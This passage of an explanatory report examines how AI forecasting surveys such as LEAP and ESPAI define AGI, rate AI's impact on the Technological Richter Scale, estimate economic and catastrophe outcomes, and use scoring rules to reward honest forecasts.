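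This was one of 18 questions, and Karger argued, fairly, that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. People quoted this question because it was one of the few about AI progress as a whole.

### A date that depends on arrival

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. If a survey had asked only "When will AGI arrive?", some respondents could now consider the question settled while others still expect to wait decades.

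LEAP had avoided this problem in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, by defining AGI as an AI system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

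| | HLMI in ESPAI | AGI in LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | Non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks |
| Cost | Cheaper than human workers | Up to five times the cost of human labour |
| Availability | Feasible | On the market |
| Who decides | Not specified | A majority of LEAP panelists |
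| Assumption behind the date | No major disruption to science | AGI recognised before 2100 |

Even a careful definition can change when it is summarized. In a footnote to its own summary, the institute describes the standard as beating "top human performance", which is more demanding than beating the 90th percentile.

The panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. They were again forecasting what a panel would say, but this time the researchers requested a probability, which is easier to interpret than a share of votes. If AGI appears in 2045 but most panelists do not agree that it exists until 2048, the correct answer to the second question is 2048.

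The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was slightly earlier, at 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute's headline for this result gave 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI, without mentioning that the date assumes AGI arrives this century. The headline alone suggests a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The actual probability is lower because the date excludes the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% accounts for that chance.

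| Year | Chance by then, if AGI is recognised before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That is halfway between the 50% reported for 2050 and the 75% reported for 2065. If the probability rises in a straight line between those years, the unconditional median is about 2057, seven years later than the conditional one. The gap would be much larger for a more doubtful forecaster. Someone who gives AGI only a 45% chance of arriving before 2100 has no unconditional median date this century, however early their conditional median is.

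The figure of 2057 is approximate for another reason. The 80% is the middle answer to one question and 2050 is the middle answer to another, and they need not come from the same person. Take three invented experts:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |

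The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, the same as in LEAP. But the median of the experts' own overall chances is only 25%. Multiplying the medians would have been exact if the people most confident that AGI will arrive had also expected it soonest, and in practice the two beliefs probably do go together. The proper method is to multiply each panelist's answers and then take the median, which requires the individual answers.

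Comparing LEAP's date with ESPAI's is even riskier. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and lets the system cost more than a human, so as a technical achievement AGI should come before HLMI. Yet LEAP's experts gave 2050, or about 2057 without the condition, while ESPAI's respondents gave 2047. LEAP's requirements for a product on the market and a majority vote could explain part of this, as could differences in the respondents and the form of the question. With so many differences, readers can't tell from the dates which group is more optimistic about AI.

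### Checking a question before using its answer

Anyone who meets a date or a probability for advanced AI can check most of these points in a few minutes, provided the original question is available:

- Find the full definition, including whether it covers physical work and how much the system may cost.
- See whether the system has to be possible, on the market or in widespread use.
- Look for assumptions, such as uninterrupted science or the arrival of AGI this century. If a date assumes arrival, multiply by the chance of arrival.
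- Note whether respondents supplied the year or the probability.
- Check whether the forecast is about AI itself or about what a group of people will say.
- Read the questions and examples that came just before it, and the options respondents could not choose.

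## Rating the size of AI's impact: the Technological Richter Scale and other measures

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive do not cover how much it will change society, which is harder to ask about because societal impact has no unit of measurement. LEAP's researchers used the Technological Richter Scale (TRS), which Nate Silver, an American statistician best known for his election forecasts, proposed in his 2024 book *On the Edge*.

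### Technologies as earthquakes

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Silver's definition in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Silver took two features from the scale that the physicist Charles Richter devised for earthquakes in 1935. It is logarithmic, so each whole step means a tenfold larger earthquake, in Silver's account. Larger earthquakes are also rarer, with about ten of magnitude 6 for every one of magnitude 7. Silver thinks inventions follow the same pattern, with a great many that matter slightly and a handful that matter enormously.

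His levels run from 1 to 10. Level 1 is an idea that never gets beyond a passing thought, and an invention reaches Level 4 when somebody pays for it. LEAP offered its panel only Levels 5 to 10.

| Level | Description | LEAP's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The VCR |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
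| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans |

Silver thinks there have been at most about ten Level 9 inventions in history. A Level 10 technology would alter the fate of both humanity and the planet, and AI would qualify if it took over humanity's dominant position on Earth.

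Silver gave his own forecast for AI about a year after the book appeared, in ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*. He gave a 25% chance that AI "just blows our socks off" fairly soon and another 25% that it does so after one to three decades. He gave the remaining 50% to AI that is more important than the internet or the automobile but does not fundamentally change how people deal with one another. He did not assign levels to these scenarios, but the internet and the automobile are both 8s on his scale, so even the mildest scenario seems to belong at a high 8 or above.

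### The first answers

In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, panelists had to divide 100% among the six levels according to how likely AI was to be at each one at the end of 2040. Someone who expects AI to resemble electricity, but is far from sure, might put 5% on Level 6, 20% on Level 7, 50% on Level 8, 20% on Level 9 and 5% on Level 10. The researchers announced in advance that they would never settle the question because it is "inherently subjective", so nobody could earn a reward for accuracy on it.

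The averages that Murphy and colleagues report give these totals:

| Group | Levels 5 to 7 | Level 8 | Levels 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Public | 57% | 21% | 22% |

Experts considered Level 8 the most likely single level, while the public leaned towards Level 7. Superforecasters were in between. Experts gave the lower levels a 37% chance, including a 16% chance that AI will matter no more than the VCR did.

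Panelists who gave high ratings often argued that intelligence is unlike other technologies because AI can help to improve AI. Many also thought that people were adopting AI faster than earlier inventions. Those who gave low ratings expected bottlenecks. One argued that if AI speeds up most kinds of work, the steps it can't speed up will hold back everything else, just as a blockage in the Suez Canal does more damage when there are more ships. Others doubted that AI would offer ordinary people much that they want, such as better and cheaper healthcare.

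### From levels to amounts

To compare one set of probabilities with another, LEAP's researchers also calculate an expected level. They multiply each level by its probability and add up the results. When they repeated the question in spring 2026, the experts' average probabilities were 35% for Level 8, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10. Suppose the other 30% consisted of 22% on Level 7, 6% on Level 6 and 2% on Level 5. The expected level is then

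5 × 0.02 + 6 × 0.06 + 7 × 0.22 + 8 × 0.35 + 9 × 0.24 + 10 × 0.11 = 8.06,

which matches the figure that the Forecasting Research Institute gives for the experts who answered in both years.

The scale is logarithmic, so averaging levels is very different from averaging importance, and an expected level of 8.06 is not necessarily a prediction that AI will be about as important as electricity. A forecaster who is certain of Level 8 and another who gives even odds to Level 6 and Level 10 both have an expected level of 8. But if each level is ten times as important as the one below, the second forecaster expects about fifty times as much impact as the first.

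The same arithmetic gives each level's share of the impact that LEAP's experts expect. If Level 8 has a value of 1 and each step is tenfold, Level 9 is worth 10 and Level 10 is worth 100. Multiplying these values by the experts' probabilities gives 0.35 for Level 8, 2.4 for Level 9 and 11 for Level 10, and the lower levels add about 0.02. Level 10 therefore accounts for 11 of the total 13.77, or 80%. If each level is instead twice as important as the one below, Level 9 is worth 2 and Level 10 is worth 4, and the shares are much more even.

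| Level | Probability | Share of expected impact, tenfold steps | Share of expected impact, doubling steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 30% | Under 1% | 9% |
| 8 | 35% | 3% | 25% |
| 9 | 24% | 17% | 34% |
| 10 | 11% | 80% | 31% |

The split of the lowest 30% is invented, but it has little effect on Level 10's share. Whatever split is used, that share is about 80% if each level counts ten times as much as the one below it, and 31% to 34% if each counts twice as much.

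If each level means ten times the impact of the one below, a policymaker who cares about expected impact should think mostly about Level 10, to which experts give one chance in nine. Levels 8 and 9 deserve about as much attention as Level 10 if the impact only doubles at each step. LEAP told the panelists only that the scale was "roughly logarithmic", and we can't tell from their answers which multiplier, if any, they had in mind.

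### A scale without an instrument

Seismologists measure earthquakes with instruments and can count how often each magnitude occurs. Even for earthquakes, the size of a step depends on what they measure. One step up means ten times as much ground movement but about 32 times as much energy. If each step on the Technological Richter Scale meant 32 times as much impact, Level 10 would account for 93% of the expected impact.

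LEAP's labels rate a technology by its rarity because no instrument measures importance directly. The periods start at a year, and each is ten times as long as the one before. But rarity gives only a ranking. The tallest person in a city of a million is much rarer than the tallest in a village of a hundred, yet may be only a head taller. Likewise, the most important invention of a millennium must outrank the best of every other century in it, but could do so by a little or a lot.

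The examples are also unevenly spaced. Silver puts Post-it notes at 6.0, the VCR at 6.8 or 6.9, and credit cards in the low 7s. LEAP uses the VCR and credit cards to illustrate different levels, but if credit cards are at 7.1, they are only about twice as important as the VCR, even if each level is ten times as important as the one below it.

People disagree about where past technologies belong, too. Silver puts blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. In polls Mowshowitz ran, blockchain lost overwhelmingly to various 6s. He would rate it a low 6 at best and thinks credit cards could be an 8. In another poll, electricity easily beat the internet and the automobile, although Silver gives all three an 8.

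Sources differ even on the one past example of a 10. Silver's example is the last twelve thousand years or so, when humans became the dominant species and began to reshape the Earth. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* gives the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, hundreds of thousands of years earlier. LEAP's phrase, "the rise of humans", could refer to either.

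A more serious problem is that LEAP's panelists disagreed about where AI already stood in 2025. Those with low forecasts often put it at Level 5 or 6. Most of those with high forecasts thought it had passed Level 6, many thought it had reached Level 7, and some argued for Level 8 in advanced economies. If two panelists both expect AI to rise two levels by 2040, but one starts from Level 5 and the other from Level 8, they will answer 7 and 10. Since the panelists were all rating the same technology in the same year, some of their disagreement about 2040 must come from how they read the scale.

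*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about whether AGI will transform society are mainly subjective disagreements about the history and future of technological change. This is probably too strong as a general claim, since people also disagree about things researchers can check, such as how quickly AI systems improve. But the claim fits the Technological Richter Scale better than it fits most questions, because every rating depends on a view of how much electricity or the wheel mattered.

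LEAP could reduce this problem by having panelists rate a few familiar technologies, such as the internet and antibiotics, before they rate AI. Someone who puts the internet at 7 and AI at 8 may well have the same view of AI as someone who puts them at 8 and 9.

### Net impact by 2040

LEAP's question is about AI's "net impact on human society", and the word "net" is ambiguous. A panelist who expects AI to cure several cancers and put millions of people out of work might subtract the harm from the benefit and choose Level 6, or treat both as signs of importance and choose Level 9.

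The examples favour the second reading. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, but the automobile is an 8, and Silver rates nuclear weapons a 9 because of the harm they could do. On this reading, though, the experts' 11% for Level 10 includes both a golden age and human extinction. A chart in Silver's book separates good outcomes from bad ones at each level, with even odds at Level 10. Mowshowitz thinks the odds there are worse. LEAP's version of the scale does not separate good outcomes from bad ones.

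Another difficulty is that Silver rates nuclear weapons partly on what they might do. By his reasoning, an AI system that could destroy humanity in 2040 would be at least a 9 even if it had done no harm by then. A panelist who counts only what has happened by 2040 would choose a lower level.

Ratings also depend on the deadline. The end of 2040 comes 18 years after the release of ChatGPT, and electricity took longer than that to raise productivity in American factories. A panel rating electricity on the same schedule might have given it a 7. Several LEAP participants with low forecasts argued along these lines, and one said that computers took about 25 years to have their effect.

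Mowshowitz, by contrast, rates AI by what it will eventually do. He wrote in 2024 that AI was already certain to reach Level 8 even if the models stopped improving, because people would spend years finding uses for them. Someone could agree with him and still expect AI to have reached only Level 7 by 2040.

### Why the question is still worth asking

A single statistic could not easily replace the TRS. Electricity lit homes, rearranged factories and made radio possible, and no one number measures the combined effect. LEAP's narrower questions cover measures such as the share of work hours that AI assists, but AI could transform warfare or friendship without much affecting that share. A person answering the TRS question can consider all of AI's effects, including ones the survey's designers didn't think of.

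The question is also short, and its examples are familiar enough for the public to answer it. Asking the same people again reduces the problem of differing interpretations, because someone with an unusual idea of Level 8 will probably have the same idea a year later. The answers are therefore better evidence of changes in opinion and of differences between groups than of how large the impact will be.

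Mowshowitz finds the scale useful in arguments about safety. He thinks many people who say AI will turn out fine really mean that it won't get past about Level 8. If they said so, the two sides could argue about how capable AI will become, which is their actual disagreement.

### Comparisons with past revolutions

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI also uses a historical comparison, but it sets a single threshold, the agricultural or industrial revolution. LEAP lists both as examples of Level 9, so the 32% that experts gave to Levels 9 and 10 is roughly their 2025 estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040. That figure may be slightly too high, because LEAP also puts the wheel at Level 9, and some panelists may consider the wheel less transformative than either revolution.

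In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone distinguish three levels of societal change from AI. Narrowly transformative AI brings practically irreversible change to one area of society, such as warfare or education. Transformative AI brings such change to most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI brings change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

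This approach makes the breadth of change explicit, whereas the TRS combines breadth and depth in one number. Nuclear weapons would seem to be narrowly transformative because they changed war far more than daily life, although Silver ranks them with fire and agriculture. But anyone using the three levels still has to judge how much past technologies mattered, and there is no agreed test for whether AI has reached a given level.

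### Economic growth

Economic growth is measured in percent per year, and governments publish the figures. The XPT set a threshold by asking forecasters whether world output in some year before 2100 would be more than 15% above its previous annual record. An economy that kept growing at 15% a year would double in five years. In recent decades the world economy has usually grown by about 3% a year.

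The most detailed forecasts of this kind come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Respondents first gave overall forecasts for growth, productivity, labour force participation and wealth inequality. They then gave a probability for each of three scenarios for AI in 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress, much as in LEAP) and forecast the same quantities again assuming each scenario had come true.

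The median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Economists forecast such modest growth even though, on average, they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress.

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year, and the experts as a whole expected about 4%. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs. Economists thought the richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth. These would be large changes, but each has a precedent in American history. For example, growth was comparably fast after the Second World War, and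 labor force participation was about as low before women entered the workforce in large numbers.

The scenarios also allowed Karger and colleagues to find out why people disagree. Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect 2% growth otherwise, but disagree about the economics. If one expects 3% growth under rapid progress and the other 8%, their overall forecasts are 2.3% and 3.8%. Two others might agree that rapid progress would bring 3.5% growth but disagree about AI, giving rapid progress chances of 20% and 60%. Their overall forecasts would be 2.3% and 2.9%. Among the experts in the survey, most of the disagreement about the long run was about economics. A TRS answer can't separate these two kinds of disagreement, because someone may give a low rating if they doubt that AI will improve much or that better AI would change much.

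Growth is also an imperfect measure of impact. American output per person grew by about 2% a year through the spread of electricity, the automobile and the computer, so even a technology of the century may barely change the growth rate. An expert can therefore put AI at Level 8 and forecast 2.5% growth without contradiction. Growth also doesn't show who benefits. Karger and colleagues cite a model of an economy with AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless the government redistributes income.

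### Deaths and damage

Catastrophe thresholds measure only harm. LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, defined a catastrophe as more than one in ten people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end. That would now be over 800 million people. By comparison, the Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe, assuming either slow or rapid progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

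| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of faster progress. A world where AI advances rapidly may differ in other ways that could add to the risk, such as rival countries racing to build it.

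Counting deaths is easier than rating importance, but it can be hard to decide whether AI caused them. If terrorists used a chatbot's advice to make a virus, people would disagree about whether it was an AI catastrophe. This kind of disagreement affects the institute's finding that, if progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Some panelists gave AI a high share because they thought it would play a part in almost any disaster, while others counted the main dangers that don't depend on AI as separate risks.

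The same survey set a much lower threshold for a major harm event, at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause one by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the 50-death threshold is equivalent to about $650 million, less than a hundredth of the financial one. A software fault that crashed one passenger train could qualify, while a cyberattack that cost $90 billion and killed nobody would not.

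MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap* uses separate scales for deaths, property damage, financial loss, privacy and several other harms, which avoids having to weigh one kind of harm against another. Its "severe" level covers up to a million deaths, or property damage of between $100 million and $10 billion. The next level down covers up to 99 deaths, or damage of between $1 million and $100 million. Between these two levels, the upper limit rises about ten-thousandfold for deaths but only a hundredfold for damage, so a step on one scale isn't equivalent to a step on another.

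The catastrophe forecasts give some idea of what experts mean by Level 10. Experts gave Level 10 an average 11% chance by 2040, while the median expert gave an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity no more than a 5% chance by 2050, even if progress is rapid. The gap suggests that much of the 11% is for worlds that AI has changed beyond recognition without killing that many people. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because a few very worried experts can raise an average without moving the median.

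## Rewarding honest answers when the outcome is decades away

People answering surveys about AI may exaggerate to make a point, or give a round number to save time. Paying for accuracy discourages both, but only if the right answer eventually becomes known. ESPAI pays respondents the same amount whatever they answer. LEAP adds prizes for accuracy. Its scoring formulas suit questions about next year, but they can't be applied to questions about 2100 for another seven decades.

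### Scoring a probability

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. LEAP uses the best-known one, the Brier score, for yes-or-no questions. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Her expected penalty depends on what she reports:

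| Reported chance | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r, her expected squared-error penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p, so she always does best by reporting what she believes. This wouldn't hold if the penalty were the absolute difference between her report and the outcome. A forecaster who believed 70% would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would do best to claim certainty.

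The incentive to answer honestly is very weak for rare events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on major risks, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow. A forecaster who believed that figure but reported 1%, about twelve times as much, would add less than 0.0001 to her expected penalty.

### Scoring a percentile

LEAP scores percentile forecasts with the quantile score, also called pinball loss. The penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on which side the outcome falls. For a 25th percentile, the weight is 0.75 if the outcome is below the forecast and 0.25 if it is above. If the forecast is 10, the penalty is 0.75 × 4 = 3 when the outcome is 6, and 0.25 × 4 = 1 when the outcome is 14.

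The three-to-one ratio makes the forecaster's true 25th percentile her best answer. Suppose she is considering a forecast of 10 but thinks there is a 10% chance that the outcome will be below that. Raising her forecast slightly would have a 10% chance of increasing her penalty by 0.75 per unit and a 90% chance of reducing it by 0.25 per unit, so raising it lowers her expected penalty. The expected increase and reduction are equal only when the chance of a lower outcome is 25%.

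When LEAP asks for a single number, Murphy and colleagues score the answer by its squared error, which is smallest on average when people report the mean of the outcomes they expect. The expert described earlier, who expected either 86% or 20% of the panel to vote for "rapid" progress, therefore does best by reporting the weighted average, 35%, even though she is nearly sure the vote won't be close to it.

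### The trouble with a prize for the winner

These rules work when everyone's payment rises steadily with their score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out that awarding a prize only to the best forecaster distorts the incentives.

Suppose eleven forecasters all believe an event has a 70% chance, and they compete for $1,000 that goes to the best Brier score, with ties shared. If they all report 70%, each gets about $91. If one of them reports 100%, she wins the full $1,000 if the event happens, so her expected winnings are $700. Her expected Brier penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.30, but the prize depends only on beating the others, and reporting 70% would only tie with them.

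Asking more questions reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove the temptation to answer dishonestly. Sempere and Lawsen, in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, find this temptation in tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus, which also discourage people from sharing information. An organiser who can afford only one prize could hold a draw in which a better score gives a better chance of winning.

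### Predicting other forecasters

LEAP's questions about catastrophe run to 2100. At 3% interest, a promise of $100 in 2100 is worth about $11 today, and few panelists will live to collect it. Extinction forecasts are even harder to reward, because a forecaster who gives extinction a high probability can be proved right only if nobody is left to pay. Forecasters also learn nothing about their accuracy until the outcome arrives, and scoring rules may not keep them attentive in the meantime, as Mandal, Radanović and Parkes note in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*.

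Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into separate groups, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and judge well, their best prediction of its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

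Forecasters rewarded for matching each other's answers can also win without careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, with a prize for all three if their answers match. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once everyone has settled on one of these answers, nobody gains by changing. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person will always do the careful work, and that anyone who does it will reach 500 million, only 500 million can win the prize.

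The second of those assumptions is doubtful for AI, since well-informed people who have studied its risks for months still disagree. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning a choice people converge on without communicating. ESPAI's widely quoted 5% median for extinction or something similarly bad is also a natural Schelling point, and it may be easier to agree on because finding it takes much less work than working out a careful answer.

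### Testing the method

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve at the end of the month, including Covid cases in India, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. Online participants gave five percentiles for each quantity. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three incentives: $100 for the five people closest to the actual outcomes, $100 for the five closest to a panel of superforecasters, or $100 for five people drawn by lot. The 17 superforecasters on the panel competed for prizes based on the outcomes.

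| Group | People | Error at the 50th percentile | Error across all five percentiles | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by lot | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored on superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

The errors are group medians, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower numbers mean greater accuracy. On the main measure, the error at the 50th percentile, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on outcomes, and both had errors about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the lottery's.

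Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on the measure that used all five percentiles, which added up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome. Any spread adds to the expected error, so unlike the quantile score, this measure wrongly favours people who give five nearly identical numbers. The reciprocal group gave wider typical ranges than the outcome group on eight of the ten questions, so it may have scored worse because it expressed more uncertainty.

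The experiment shows that people will work about as hard to match a respected panel's answers as to match reality. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of the distant future, because participants could look up recent figures for every quantity and the panel was itself paid for real accuracy. On a question about 2100, neither group's answers can be checked against the outcome for decades, so each group can only try to match the other.

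A second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how 13 policies or bundles of policies, such as a mask mandate, would change the number of US Covid deaths. Nobody would observe the results of most of these policies, so each team was paid for matching the other's median. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020.

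Agreement of this kind suggests that the forecasters made an effort, but it is weak evidence that they were accurate. The same forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy, which could later be checked. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, and the median forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September.

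### Asking for an opinion and a prediction

In reciprocal scoring, each forecaster gives one number, so an organiser can't separate the forecaster's own view from her prediction of her peers' views. In two other methods, forecasters give both.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, works in three steps:

1. Each person answers a question, for example whether AI has at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century.
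2. Each person also predicts what share of the group will give each answer.
3. The organiser rewards accurate predictions, and adds a bonus for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 30% of the group answer yes, but the average prediction was that 20% would. The bonus for each answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share (strictly, a geometric average of the predictions). The minority who said yes get ln(30/20), or +0.41, a higher bonus than the majority who said no, who get ln(70/80), or −0.13.

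An honest answer is the most likely to earn the bonus because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. People who worry about AI, for example, tend to expect more worriers than other people do. A worried person will therefore expect the group to underestimate how common her view is, so answering truthfully gives her the best chance of the bonus.

Cvitanić and colleagues proposed choice matching in 2019. It uses the same two questions but replaces the bonus. A person's reward depends partly on how well she predicted the group's answers and partly on how well others who chose her answer predicted them. If the worried 30% predict their own share correctly while the rest put it at 16%, a worried person who pretends not to be worried ties part of her reward to predictions she considers worse than her own. The method is easier to explain than the truth serum because it needs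 no logarithms, but researchers first have to turn a probability question into a multiple-choice one.

Both methods assume that people who hold the same opinion draw similar conclusions about everyone else. Publicity could make that assumption false. If news reports have convinced most researchers that half their colleagues fear a catastrophe, and a worried researcher knows the real share is 30%, she should expect her honest answer to be less common than predicted, so she would expect a higher score from the truth serum if she said no.

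### When matching peers hides the truth

According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, peer-based scores evaluate forecasters' skill almost as well as scores based on real outcomes do. This makes sense when good forecasters have similar information and no one expects the group to be biased.

Those conditions fail when a forecaster holds a well-founded minority view. In the model Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares both about being right and about the prize for matching others, so her best answer is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects others to say. A forecaster who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% but expects her peers to say 5% will report 12.5% if she cares equally about both goals, and about 9% if the prize matters three times as much to her as being right. A larger prize may make everyone work harder, but it also moves dissenters' answers closer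 to the group's.

Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to address the problem of private information. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the team will miss it only about 0.5% of the time, so a forecaster who has read it can safely use it. A team of twelve, the size used in their study, would miss it 28% of the time. And if an engineer knows about her employer's unreleased AI model, other teams can't find that information by searching harder.

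Of the 19 participants in the pandemic study who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said their answers had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven people also said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate.

For AI, the truth serum and choice matching therefore seem safer than reciprocal scoring, because a dissenter can state her own view and predict that most people will reject it. But no peer-based method checks answers against what actually happens, so a panel whose members honestly share a mistake will get good scores. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) sensibly proposes using peer-based scores to supplement objective ones.

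### How LEAP settles its questions

Murphy and colleagues use published data where they can. One question is about the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. If no credible results are available, the institute will consult at least three experts outside the panel. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute will try to commission a test on the old version.

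Where no data exist, LEAP will resolve a question by asking its panelists on the resolution date for a "nowcast", their best estimate of the true value. Estimating conditions in 2030 should be much easier in 2030 than in 2025. But a forecaster who expects the later panel to be wrong will score best by predicting its wrong answer. The panel must also still exist then. LEAP's question about AGI depends on a majority of panelists agreeing that it has arrived. The median expert expects this in 2050 if it happens this century, but the institute has promised only to run the panel for at least three years.

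Peer-based scoring is a third option, but none of the questions in the first three surveys used it. The institute was still running experiments to choose between methods, including reciprocal scoring and choice matching. It had not published its full formula for accuracy prizes, though Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts.

LEAP also awards prizes for the best rationales, the written explanations that accompany forecasts. People and language models judge the rationales by criteria the institute keeps secret so that panelists can't tailor their writing to them. These prizes encourage panelists to think and explain, but a persuasive rationale can accompany a bad forecast.

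### Reading a question that will never resolve

LEAP will never settle its question on the Technological Richter Scale (TRS), so the only performance rewards were prizes for explanations. In 2025, LEAP asked panelists for their true beliefs and promised ten prizes of $200 for the most thoughtful and informative explanations. A panelist who believed AI would reach Level 8 lost nothing by putting most of her probability on Level 10. She even had a slight reason to do so if she thought a dramatic forecast would make her explanation more interesting.

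The temptation was probably small, because the prizes averaged just over a dollar per participant if all of LEAP's roughly 1,800 participants competed for them, compared with the $167 an expert receives for completing a survey. The missing accuracy reward may not have mattered much either. In the 2021 experiment, paying for accuracy improved forecasts by less than the gap between ordinary participants and superforecasters, even though participants could look up data on those questions. Panelists can't find out through research how AI in 2040 will compare with electricity, so a reward would probably have helped them less.

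The TRS percentages are therefore best read as the results of a careful opinion poll. They show how important thoughtful people say AI will be, and nobody had a financial reason to move towards the majority. But they can't count towards anyone's forecasting record, and readers can't tell a considered forecast from an expression of hope or alarm.

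## Combining individual answers into a group estimate

Grace and colleagues calculated ESPAI's best-known figure, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, from 1,714 people's answers. They fitted a curve to each person's answers to get that person's probability for every future year, then averaged the curves. Both steps involve choices, and those made in the averaging affect the estimate far more.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

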